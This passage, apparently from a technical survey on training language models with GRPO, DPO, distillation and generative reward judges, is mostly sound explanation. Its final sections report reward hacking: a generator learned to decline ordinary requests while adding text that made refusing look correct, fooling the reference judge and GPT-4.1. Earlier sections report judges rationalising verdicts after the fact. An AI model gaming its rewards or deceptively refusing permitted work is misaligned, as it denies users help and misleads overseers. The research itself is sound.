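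Any bonus that multiplies a whole group's rewards by the same number disappears for the same reason. When Raychev and colleagues trained judges, they doubled the reward for correct verdicts if the judge was right in both orders of presentation. But within each group, either every correct verdict got the bonus or none did, and wrong verdicts always got zero. Rewards of 2, 2, 0 and 0 standardise to the same advantages as 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the bonus had practically no effect.

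Every token in an output gets the output's advantage. For each token, the program also takes the ratio $\rho$ of its current probability to the one stored at sampling, and maximises the average of:

$$\min\!\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit, and a common choice is $\varepsilon = 0.2$, for a range of 0.8 to 1.2. If the ratio for a token in output 1 has risen to 1.25, the unclipped value is 1.25 × 1.41 = 1.77 and the clipped value is 1.2 × 1.41 = 1.70. The program takes the smaller value, 1.70, which stays the same if the token becomes even more probable, so the token stops contributing to the update. A token in output 4 also stops contributing once its ratio falls below 0.8. But if a token in output 4 has become more probable, the unclipped value is the smaller one, and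 training keeps lowering the token's probability. Clipping thus limits how far one batch can change a token's probability in the direction set by its advantage, while still allowing corrections.

*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question and made a single update from each batch. With one update per batch, all the ratios are 1 and clipping has no effect. The paper also averaged the result over each output's tokens, a step that Lanchantin and colleagues left out because it can bias the training. Dividing by length makes the update to each token of a long output smaller, so a long bad answer loses less probability per token than a short one.

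GRPO discards the group's overall quality, so scores of 9, 8, 8 and 7 produce the same update as 3, 2, 2 and 1. Developers usually choose it when they have numerical rewards and can generate large groups during training. With only two outputs per input, the advantages are always +1 and −1 unless the rewards tie, so GRPO, like DPO, uses only the information about which output scored higher.

A single advantage for a whole output is also crude, because a failed solution may contain several correct steps. *DeepSeekMath* tried using a judge that scores each reasoning step separately. A token's advantage was then the sum of the standardised rewards for its own step and all later steps.

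### Groups with equal rewards

If all outputs in a group have the same reward, none deviates from the mean, so every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. DPO has no better or worse output to pair in such a group. These groups are common when rewards are right-or-wrong, and Lanchantin and colleagues' program skipped about half of the mathematics problems in each batch because of them. Generating and scoring answers to the skipped problems still takes computing time. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that trains only on groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

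Skipping these groups can help. Xiong and colleagues compared GRPO with Reinforce, an older rule that multiplies the gradient by the reward itself, in their case +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. When all four answers are wrong, Reinforce makes all of them less probable and has no better answer to make more probable. Xiong and colleagues found that such groups can do serious harm, and that leaving them out explained most of GRPO's advantage over Reinforce. Reinforce scored 53.9, GRPO scored 56.3, and Reinforce without the all-wrong and all-correct groups scored 56.4. Standardising the rewards mattered little.

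A judge with fine-grained scores causes a different problem. Its scores are seldom exactly equal, and standardising magnifies even tiny differences. Scores of 7.02, 7.00, 7.00 and 6.98 become +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, just as 8, 6, 6 and 4 do, so the update is equally large even though differences of 0.02 are probably noise. If the program subtracts the mean without dividing, as Lanchantin and colleagues did, the largest advantages are only ±0.02. The program could also skip groups whose scores vary less than the judge's repeated scores for a single output.

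### How data go stale, and what reuse costs

Generating and scoring outputs is slow, so most programs make several updates from each batch. After the first update, the outputs come from a slightly outdated generator. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, measure this staleness as the number of updates per batch:

$$\mu = \frac{\text{inputs sampled in one round}}{\text{inputs used in one update}}$$

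With $\mu = 1$, every update uses fresh outputs. A typical value is 4. Liu, Yu and colleagues also used 4, with batches of 1,024, and updated on 256 at a time.

Greater staleness normally lowers the result. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that average accuracy fell for every algorithm tested when the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16. Tian and colleagues went as far as 1,024. They trained five models on mathematics problems with checkable answers, always for 4,096 updates, and also tested a corrected version of GRPO:

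| Model | Accuracy, $\mu$ = 4 | Accuracy, $\mu$ = 1,024 | Accuracy, $\mu$ = 1,024, corrected | Hours, $\mu$ = 4 | Hours, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.6 | 18.3 | 22.9 | 22.7 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5 | 25.5 | 29.7 | 20.5 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 48.0 | 23.7 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.3 | 41.2 | 48.2 | 58.2 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1 | 60.2 | 68.6 | 61.9 | 51.3 |

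Ordinary GRPO lost between 4 and 9 points. As the generator drifted from the version that wrote the outputs, more tokens fell outside the clipping range and stopped contributing, so learning levelled off. When Tian and colleagues widened the range to 0–5, the generator learned quickly at first and then collapsed.

They traced the collapse to outputs with negative advantages, meaning those that scored below average. Each update uses different outputs, but the same old version of the generator wrote all of them. After many updates that make below-average outputs less probable, a token in one that hasn't been used yet can be thousands of times less probable than when it was sampled. The current generator would almost never write the text up to and including that token, but the update still adjusts the tokens after it. GRPO doesn't correct for this because each ratio covers a single token and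 not the text before it. Leaving out only the very improbable tokens didn't prevent the collapse, but leaving out the tokens after them did. The corrected version uses the wider range and drops a below-average output entirely once any of its tokens falls below one ten-thousandth of its original probability.

The correction recovered the lost accuracy for four of the five models and cut training time by about a third on average. The accuracies come from the saved version of each model that scored best on the test benchmarks, so they are somewhat inflated for all methods. The experiments used rules rather than a judge, so they can't show whether stale data make a generator more likely to exploit a judge's mistakes.

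The saving comes from switching less often between writing and training, not from scoring fewer outputs, since every run had the same sampling budget. When judge calls are the main expense, another of their experiments is more relevant. It used one fixed set of scored answers and varied only the number of inputs per update. The model reached 44.2% accuracy with 1,259 small updates and 41.9% with 157 large ones, so the extra updates helped more than staleness hurt. Fresh data still helped. With the number of updates fixed at 4,096, accuracy was 48.0% with four rounds of sampling and 45.7% with one.

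Interrupted sampling can also distort a batch. DeepSeek points out that if a program restarts unfinished outputs from scratch after an interruption, short outputs are more likely to be completed, and the generator learns to write shorter ones. DeepSeek's system saves each token as the generator writes it and resumes from the saved tokens after an interruption.

### What the KL penalty does

GRPO subtracts the KL penalty from its objective, whereas PPO usually subtracts it from the reward at each token. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the penalty from each sampled token:

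$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

A token that has become twice as probable adds 0.19 to the penalty, one that has become half as probable adds 0.31, and an unchanged one adds nothing. The penalty doesn't depend on the reward, so it pulls the generator back towards the starting model even in groups where every advantage is zero.

The evidence for the penalty is mixed. *DeepSeekMath* used a weight of 0.04, while *Reasoning Curriculum* omitted the penalty to encourage exploration. Liu, Yu and colleagues left it out of their main experiments because they saw no benefit. To test whether it could prevent reward hacking, they then trained an 8-billion-parameter generator against a judge that scored without reasoning, using penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Reward hacking, as measured by the reference judge, was similar at every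 weight. The test covered only one generator paired with one easily exploited judge, but the result agrees with what Leo Gao and colleagues reported in 2023.

Raychev and colleagues varied $\beta$ in online DPO from 0.1 down to 0.002. They measured quality in Elo ratings, calculated from wins and losses in pairwise comparisons judged by the reference judge. The peak rating rose from 357 at the largest $\beta$ to 1,122 at the smallest, although 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. At its peak rating, the generator trained with the largest $\beta$ had a KL divergence of only about 0.06 from its starting model, compared with 0.89 for the one trained with the smallest. Part of the rating gap may therefore exist only because a large $\beta$ slowed the training, which ended after 260 steps.

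The two experiments test slightly different things, because setting $\beta$ to zero removes the penalty in GRPO, but in DPO it would make the loss constant and stop all learning. The best value for DPO must therefore be above zero, and Raychev and colleagues didn't find the point at which lowering it stops helping. In both studies, a learned judge, not people, measured the quality. A reasonable starting point is a small penalty, or none with GRPO, as long as a reference judge checks the outputs throughout training. Without the penalty, GRPO also doesn't need to keep the frozen copy in memory.

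### Training another model on stored outputs

Filtered fine-tuning carries over directly to a model that didn't write the outputs, since it needs only the text of the best ones.

DPO needs more care, because its loss compares the model being trained with a reference model that should resemble the one that generated the pairs. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the generating model itself as the reference. If it isn't available, they advise first fine-tuning the new model on the preferred outputs and using the result as the reference. This makes the stored outputs more probable under the new model before DPO training starts.

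GRPO is a poor fit for training a new model on another model's outputs, because it weakens updates towards unfamiliar tokens, which are what the new model would have to learn. If a good output contains a token to which the original model gave a probability of 0.50 and the new model gives 0.02, the ratio is 0.04, so the update towards that token has only 4% of its normal strength.

Every rule works less well when the outputs come from another model. The main drawback, described in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), is that the new model gets no training on the situations its own mistakes lead to. For example, a model that has only imitated clean solutions has had no practice in continuing after a mistake of its own. The rejected outputs are also less useful, because they contain the other model's mistakes, and making those less probable achieves little if the new model would never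 have made them.

### Merging specialists into one model

*On-policy distillation* avoids this loss by having the new model, the student, write the outputs while a stronger model, the teacher, corrects them. DeepSeek used this method to train DeepSeek-V4. It first trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following. It fine-tuned each specialist on examples from its area and then trained it with GRPO, using rewards from rules and tests where possible and from a rubric-based judge elsewhere. DeepSeek then distilled more than ten specialists into a single student, replacing the mixed reinforcement learning stage it had used for its previous model.

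In this stage the student writes an output to a prompt. The specialist for that kind of prompt reads the output and computes, at every position, its own probabilities for the next token. The program then moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's by minimising:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The loss contains no reward, so the judges' preferences reach the student only through the specialists, along with any bias the specialists learned from the judges.

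A small example shows how to compute the divergence at one position. Suppose the student gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the specialist gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The divergence is the student's average of the logarithm of its own probability divided by the specialist's:

$$0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.7} + 0.3\ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.2} + 0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.1} \approx 0.09$$

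A less demanding method uses only the probability of the token the student wrote. Its estimate is then −0.34, 0.41 or 0.69, depending on the token. Over many samples the estimates average 0.09, but each one is far off and the first has the wrong sign. DeepSeek found that such noise often makes training unstable, so it used the probabilities of the full vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. Storing them all would take too much memory, so the system keeps the specialist's final internal state at each position and recomputes the probabilities from it. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model that nonetheless learned from seven specialists with the single-token method.

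On-policy distillation takes far more computing than fine-tuning on the specialists' outputs, and may bring little extra benefit. Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, compared the two methods on four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained five specialists from each model, merged three of them into one student for each of two sets of tasks, and measured how much of the specialists' improvement the student recovered. For the largest model, fine-tuning on the specialists' successful outputs recovered 98% in one set and 99% in the other, and on-policy distillation recovered the same shares. Fine-tuning took 26 and 18 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation took 383 and 416. These figures exclude the one-time computing needed to generate the specialists' outputs.

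Xie and colleagues argue that earlier studies favoured on-policy distillation because they hadn't set up fine-tuning properly. They repeated four published comparisons with separately chosen learning rates and only successful outputs from the teacher, and the gap between the two methods shrank in all four, in one case from 5.5 points to 0.5. The rewards are used to filter the teacher's outputs. Removing the failed ones raised recovery from fine-tuning by about 7 percentage points, but recovery from on-policy distillation by less than 2.

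DeepSeek used the method to avoid the performance loss that often comes with mixed reinforcement learning or merging weights. In Xie and colleagues' tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, mixed reinforcement learning matched the specialists, and a weighted combination of the specialists' weights recovered 99% of their gains without further training. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, combining weights recovered only 87%. These results give some reason to doubt that on-policy distillation is necessary, but three specialists and small models are a much easier case than DeepSeek-V4, which has up to 1.6 trillion parameters, so they don't settle the question at that scale.

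On-policy distillation did have a clear benefit when the specialists were larger than the student. Xie and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student from 8-billion-parameter specialists:

| Tasks | Method | Specialists' gains recovered | Change on unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, instructions, database queries | Fine-tuning on outputs | 92.5% | −9.2 points |
| | On-policy distillation | 77.4% | −2.3 points |
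| Three interactive tasks | Fine-tuning on outputs | 99.3% | −14.8 points |
| | On-policy distillation | 73.3% | −3.3 points |

Imitating a very different model taught the student more of the target skills but damaged its other abilities. A developer who needs one narrow skill may accept this damage, but it would make a general assistant worse.

The student recovers less when it writes the outputs itself, perhaps because the divergence weights each term by the student's own probabilities. A token to which the student gives very low probability therefore has little influence. If the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.001, the push towards that token is about a hundredth as strong as in ordinary fine-tuning on it. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) measures this mismatch by how many of the most likely next tokens the two models share, and likewise finds the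 teacher's guidance harder to use when they share few.

The student's starting point therefore matters. In *No Pain, More Gain*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that distillation can fail to recover some skills when the specialists went through different kinds of training, and that a starting model's benchmark scores don't reliably predict how well it will learn. They start the student from an equal combination of the specialists' weights, then add more of a specialist's weight changes during distillation whenever the student lags in that specialist's area. With five areas, this recovered more of the specialists' abilities on average than starting from the equal combination alone or from a fine-tuned model.

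## Training the judge on its own scored judgements

A generative reward model is itself a generator. It takes a request with one or more candidate outputs and generates reasoning followed by a verdict. The update rules that train other generators can therefore train it too, with a reward for agreeing with an outside label, called the *reference verdict*.

Suppose the judge in the ocean example writes four judgements, choosing "Dolphin and shark" in the first two and the longer sentence in the last two. If a person preferred "Dolphin and shark", the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and GRPO turns them into advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update makes every token in the first two judgements more probable, including those in the reasoning.

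### Why the judge can't supply its own reward

If the reward were the score the judge writes, the judge would learn to give every output the top score. If the reward were agreement with the judge's own verdict, every judgement would earn 1, so all the advantages would be zero.

A subtler version uses the majority of several judgements as the reference. Suppose six of eight judgements wrongly choose the longer sentence. Those six get advantages of +0.58 and the other two get −1.73, so training makes the judge more likely to repeat the mistake. Training on the majority can bring the accuracy of a single judgement closer to that of a majority vote, but correcting a mistake that the judge makes most of the time requires outside information.

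### Where reference verdicts come from

Human preferences are the most direct source of labels. In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024), one annotator chose the better answer and another checked the choice. This is slow and covers only the pairs that somebody has labelled.

A stronger judge can label any pair. Liu, Yu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, to produce about 164,000 training examples. But a judge trained on such labels adds its own errors to those of the stronger judge. Raychev and colleagues' reference judge matched the Reddit votes on 79% of pairs. In their comparison of training methods, the best 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with that reference on 83.2%. If the small judge's disagreements were unrelated to the reference's errors, it would match the votes on only about 69%.

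Checkable answers avoid this problem. In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) had two models answer questions with known answers several times, then used a rule to separate right answers from wrong ones. A right answer and a wrong one make a pair with a reliable label. Such pairs teach a judge to recognise correctness, but not tact or style, so they added human preferences for open-ended requests.

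A further option is a judge of judgements, a model that reads the judge's critique and decides whether it is sound. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tested three models in this role on 49 labelled critiques. It also tested them on an easier task, comparing the critique's main points with those of a critique written by a person:

| Model | Accuracy without a human critique | Accuracy with a human critique |
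|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| gpt-5-mini | 49% | 86% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 27% | 73% |

Each critique accounts for two percentage points, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gaps are large. A judge of judgements appears to need outside information as much as the judge does.

Written human critiques contain more information than preference labels because they explain the reasons for a choice, but they are scarce. In *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs had critiques, and the rest had only preference labels.

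### Training methods and their accuracy

Four studies compared ways of training a judge from such references. Each column uses different models and test data, so the percentages are comparable only within a column:

| Training method | Raychev and colleagues (4B, stories) | Ye and colleagues (7B, text creation) | Mahan and colleagues (8B, general requests) | Li and colleagues (4B, seven benchmarks) |
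|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | 53.6 | 67.8 | 62.9 |
| Supervised verdicts, no reasoning | – | – | 73–74 | – |
| The judge's own reasoning, filtered | 60.7 | 54.6 | 67.4 | – |
| DPO | – | 72.4 | 73.9 | 65.8 |
| Another model's reasoning | 64.7 | – | 62.6 | – |
| GRPO | 83.2 | – | – | 65.9 |

**Supervised verdicts.** The simplest method trains the judge to write the correct letter immediately, by minimising the negative logarithm of that letter's probability. The loss is 0.69 when the judge gives the correct letter a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 at 0.9. Raychev and colleagues included every pair in both orders, so a judge that always picked the first story would be wrong half the time.

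This works well on familiar data. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter pairwise judge to give verdicts without reasoning, which raised its accuracy against the reference judge's labels from 79.8% to 90.0%. But the skill may not transfer. Mahan and colleagues trained judges on mathematics, coding and logic, then tested them on the reasoning questions of another benchmark, RewardBench. The judge trained to give only a verdict scored 70.8%, an untrained judge that reasoned first scored 76.6%, and a judge trained with DPO to reason first scored 87.2%.

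**Filtered reasoning.** In filtered fine-tuning, the judge learns to imitate those of its own judgements that reached the correct verdict. In all three studies that tried this, accuracy changed by one point or less. One likely reason is that a judge guessing between two answers is right half the time, so the filter keeps a lot of poor reasoning. Ye and colleagues suggest that the judge can also learn the wording that correct judgements share without learning when each judgement applies. For example, the correct judgement for one pair may say that answer 1 contains an error and answer 2 is better, while the correct judgement for another pair says the opposite.

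Better results are possible when a stronger model writes the reasoning. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *CompassJudger-2*, had a 72-billion-parameter model write judgements and kept those that matched known answers or labels. They also added a loss on the verdict token:

$$\max\big(0,\ \gamma - \log p_{\text{correct}} + \log p_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

This loss pushes the two probabilities apart until their logarithms differ by the margin $\gamma$. Their 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 72.1 on four benchmarks after training, up from 57.3. They also rewrote old judgements, varied the prompts and mixed in general instructions, so filtering may account for only part of the gain.

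DPO also uses incorrect judgements, pairing each with a correct one that the judge is trained to prefer. Ye and colleagues sampled eight judgements of each pair of answers and formed up to four training pairs from them. When all eight agreed, they could not form any. They therefore also told the judge which answer was better, once truthfully and once falsely, and had it write a judgement to fit each hint. Without the hints, accuracy on text creation was 61.3% instead of 72.4%.

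Hints are risky because the judge writes its reasons after learning the verdict. Mahan and colleagues tested a related method, training a judge to imitate reasoning that a model had written after seeing the correct choice. The judge matched DPO on familiar kinds of request but did worse than the untrained model on RewardBench.

**Distilled reasoning.** Distillation trains the judge to imitate another model's reasoning, and the results vary widely. Training only on GPT-4's reasoning lowered Mahan and colleagues' judge from 67.8% to 62.6% accuracy. Accuracy reached 71.7% when they used GPT-4's reasoning only in the first round and the judge's own filtered reasoning after that. They suspect that the judge has trouble learning from text unlike its own, a problem that also affects generators.

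Liu, Yu and colleagues had more success. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied here by 100 so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. Their 8-billion-parameter judge scored 89.3 after distillation and GRPO, compared with 86.0 after GRPO alone. For a 4-billion-parameter judge, the difference was only 0.8. They distilled the reasoning of the reference judge, so it led to exactly the verdicts that the small judge had to reproduce. The reference judge in Raychev and colleagues' study gave verdicts without reasoning, and they distilled the reasoning of Qwen3-32B instead. This may be why they gained less than five points from distillation.

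Agreement also rose with the length of the teacher's reasoning. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained judges on reasoning of three lengths. Agreement was 79.9 when the judge wrote an average of 43 tokens of reasoning, 86.0 with 200 and 89.3 with 982.

**GRPO.** Raychev and colleagues' GRPO recipe used 16 prompts per step and eight judgements of each. In a separate run, accuracy rose slowly and then quickly:

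| Training steps | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 59.7 | 61.5 | 64.5 | 68.7 | 71.5 | 79.2 | 82.3 |

A developer who stopped at step 100 would have concluded that GRPO was no better than distillation.

The 83.2% in the comparison of methods came from a favourable test, because one model had labelled both the training and the test pairs, and both came from the same collection of Reddit stories. On the several datasets and benchmarks that Li and colleagues used, GRPO beat DPO by only 0.1 points with a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.6 with a 12-billion-parameter one. The evidence that GRPO beats filtered reasoning is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it beats DPO. These comparisons don't test whether a more accurate judge also trains a better generator.

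GRPO works best on pairs that the judge gets right only some of the time. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, first trained a judge on a larger model's judgements. They then had it judge each remaining pair eight times, kept only the pairs it got right two to six times, and drew 5,000 of these for GRPO.

Training the judge this way also takes a lot of computing. Liu, Yu and colleagues needed about 10 hours on 8 processors for one pass of supervised training, but about 20 hours on 32 processors for 100 steps of GRPO, which is eight times as much computing. When GRPO followed distillation, it mainly reduced the number of malformed judgements.

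### Turning agreement into a reward

For a pairwise judge, Liu, Yu and colleagues gave 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an invalid one. A judge that gives scores can also be nearly right. For scores from 0 to 9 they used the squared error:

$$r = \frac{81 - (\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

Here $\hat{s}$ is the judge's score, $s$ is the reference score, and 81 is the largest possible squared error. The reward is 1 for an exact match, 77/81 = 0.95 for a two-point error, 0.69 for a five-point error and 0 for a nine-point error. An invalid score gets a reward of −1.

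With these rewards, one malformed judgement can largely determine the advantages in its group. Suppose one judgement is exact, two miss by two points and one is malformed. The rewards are 1, 0.95, 0.95 and −1, and the advantages are +0.62, +0.56, +0.56 and −1.73. The exact judgement gets barely more than the near misses, so the update mainly trains the judge to write a readable score. If the fourth judgement had also missed by two points, the exact one would get +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. Accuracy therefore has its full effect only in groups without malformed judgements, which fits the finding that GRPO mostly improved the format.

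Raychev and colleagues doubled the reward when the judge was right in both orders. This had no effect under GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation turns both 1, 1, 0, 0 and 2, 2, 0, 0 into +1, +1, −1, −1. Li and colleagues subtract the mean without dividing, so the advantages would be ±0.5 without the bonus and ±1 with it. But the bonus would only enlarge the updates for pairs that the judge already handles well in both orders. To teach consistency, the bonus has to differ between judgements in the same group. For example, the program could match each judgement with one from the reversed order and give the bonus only when both are correct.

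### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

A reward for the verdict alone can reinforce bad reasoning. Ye and colleagues give an example in which soldiers are building a 2,000-metre line and average 350 metres a day for the first three days. The question is how much they must build on each of the remaining two. One candidate answer gave the correct result, 475 metres, and the other gave 700 because of an arithmetic mistake. The judge chose the correct answer, but in its reasoning it described both as accurate and never mentioned the mistake. A verdict-only reward would give this judgement full marks.

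Judges often reach the correct verdict with a flawed critique because there are only two possible verdicts. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compared judges' critiques with human ones and found that 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with flawed critiques. For a 7-billion-parameter judge trained on verdicts, the share was 44%. This was rare in mathematics, where faulty reasoning seldom leads to the right number.

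Training on verdicts can widen the gap. As Ye and colleagues trained on more pairs, GPT-4o rated the judge's reasons as more correct but less consistent with its verdicts. Chen and colleagues measured a clearer decline. Their judge writes a list of criteria, compares the two answers on each one, and then gives a final verdict. They started from a judge with supervised training and applied GRPO with different rewards:

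| Training | Final verdicts correct | Criteria consistent with human feedback | Verdicts on single criteria correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 72.75 | 30.18 | 58.62 |
| GRPO, final verdict only | 74.93 | 27.43 | 54.28 |
| GRPO with rubric guidance | 75.56 | 32.47 | 56.45 |
| GRPO with criterion reward | 76.15 | 28.76 | 63.37 |
| GRPO with both | 76.68 | 35.25 | 65.75 |

When the reward depended only on the verdict, the judge chose the better answer more often, but its comparisons on individual criteria became less accurate. Chen and colleagues conclude that it learned to pick a winner first and then write comparisons to support the choice.

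### Supervising the reasoning

Chen and colleagues' criterion reward comes from a second model that sees the request, both answers and a single criterion, but not the judge's final verdict. It decides which answer is better on that criterion or calls a tie. The judge's total reward is the share of criteria on which the two models agree, plus the usual reward for the final verdict. A judge that favours answer A on every criterion can no longer get full reward just because A is the better answer overall. The second model stays fixed during training, so its decisions don't change as the judge's do.

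The judge still chooses its own criteria, and it may learn to choose easy ones. With the criterion reward alone, its verdicts on single criteria improved, but its criteria were less consistent with human feedback than before GRPO. Rubric guidance counteracts this. During training, the program shows the judge a good rubric, checks which tokens of its judgement become more probable, and favours those tokens in the update. The judge doesn't need the rubric or the second model after training.

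The reasoning improved much more than the final verdicts, which improved by less than two points over verdict-only GRPO. Another language model, Qwen3.5-Plus, scored the reasoning by comparing it with human feedback, so the reasoning scores depend partly on that model's interpretation of the feedback.

Human critiques can supervise a judge's reasoning directly. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* rewards the judge for a correct verdict and adds a bonus if its critique shares enough main points with a person's. A wrong verdict earns nothing, however good the critique. The bonus raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's average on seven benchmarks from 61.6 to 63.4 (calculated from the seven scores; the paper prints 64.8). The critiques also became more specific. They contained 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 without the bonus, and used "incorrect" more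 often and "comprehensive" less.

Most preference data has no human critiques. Judges given the bonus only where critiques exist did worse than judges trained on verdicts alone, perhaps because similar judgements earned different rewards in different parts of the data. The paper's solution is an extra model that learns to predict the bonus for the remaining pairs and keeps learning as the judge's critiques change. This added 26% to the training time of the 7-billion-parameter judge.

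Li and colleagues turn human critiques into lists of key points and train a model to write such lists for other pairs. A second model marks each point as covered, missing or misstated in the judge's critique. With $m$ points covered, $u$ missing and $e$ misstated, the critique's score is:

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A critique that covers three of five points, omits one and misstates one scores 6/9 = 0.67. If it had omitted both instead, it would score 6/8 = 0.75, so misstating a point lowers the score more than omitting it. The score increases the reward only when the verdict is correct.

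The key points also help when every judgement in a group is wrong and GRPO has no difference in reward to compare. The program shows the judge which points one of its critiques missed or misstated, without revealing the correct verdict, and asks for a new judgement. If the new verdict is right, the new judgement replaces the old one, so the rewards in the group differ.

Li and colleagues compared these methods on the same data:

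| Training | 4B judge, average of seven benchmarks | 12B judge, average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, verdict only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| GRPO with similarity to human critiques | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| GRPO with key points | 69.2 | 70.3 |

The similarity bonus, which had seemed useful in the original paper, made almost no difference here. Using key points raised the judge's average by about three points, but only because the model that writes them kept learning during the judge's training. When Li and colleagues froze that model, the 12-billion-parameter judge averaged 66.7, slightly less than with verdict-only GRPO. The score $q$ also improved the critiques. Without it, GPT-5.5 found unreliable critiques behind 25.8% of the correct verdicts, compared with 17.1% for the full method.

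For questions with known answers, a rule can check part of the reasoning without another model. Sun and colleagues found that judges gave wrong verdicts on 15–35% of the questions they could solve themselves. They therefore had the judge solve each question before comparing the answers, and rewarded it 0.5 for a correct solution and 0.5 for a correct verdict. This reduced these failures by 16.2%, compared with 6.9% when only the verdict earned a reward. The judge's average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 66.9% to 72.7%.

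Open-ended requests have no correct solution to check, so a scalar reward model scores the judge's own answer and both candidates. The judge earns the extra 0.5 if its answer scores closer to the better candidate than to the worse one. If the scalar model ranks the two candidates in the wrong order, the program ignores the scalar scores and rewards only the verdict.

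## Choosing a judge by the generator it produces

A fixed test measures a judge on outputs collected in advance. In a training loop, the generator changes with every update and produces more of the outputs that the judge overrates. A mistake that hardly affects the judge's test score can therefore become the main thing the generator learns. To find out how useful a judge is for training, a developer has to train generators with it and compare them by some other standard.

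Two large studies from 2026 evaluated many judges by the generators they produced. In both, a reference judge labelled training data for smaller judges, the smaller judges trained generators, and the reference judge rated the resulting generators. The studies reached opposite conclusions about whether a judge should reason before giving its verdict.

### Judges for general requests

Liu, Yu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge and trained Qwen3 models to imitate its scores. The judges that gave a score directly had up to 14 billion parameters, while those that reasoned first had at most 8 billion because larger ones took too much compute to run. In the main experiments, they used each judge to train three generators (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, the training judge and the reference judge both scored the generators'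 answers to 1,000 requests they had not seen.

With direct judges, most generators eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them. The reference judge's scores rose at first and then fell, and every generator showed severe reward hacking by the end. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but none prevented it.

For generators trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference judge's scores rose slowly until somewhere between 700 and 1,000 steps, then much faster. Liu, Yu and colleagues inspected about 100 outputs from the Llama generator trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge. They found that the generator consistently declined ordinary requests and added text that made declining look correct. The researchers rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to target this pattern, but the judge still failed to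 detect the deception.

The same outputs misled GPT-4.1, which serves as the judge for Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that reports how often a model's answers beat those of a fixed competitor:

| Model | Creative writing (%) | Hard prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
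| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 72.5 | 47.9 |

These figures include a correction for style. Without it, the generator trained with the pairwise judge came first on both parts, scoring 99.2% and 97.2%. Its outputs misrepresented what the user had asked for, and GPT-4.1 tended to judge them as if the misrepresentations were accurate. The benchmark used a different judge, different requests and pairwise verdicts, so a generator can score well on a fairly independent check without doing what the user asked. The two Qwen generators did not reach comparable benchmark scores, which Liu, Yu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models.

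The judges' scores on the fixed test gave little warning of any of this. Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100:

| Judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's scores for the generators |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, direct, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | Showed reward hacking |
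| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | Showed reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled from medium-length reasoning | 86.0 | Better, but below the next two rows on average |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled from long reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
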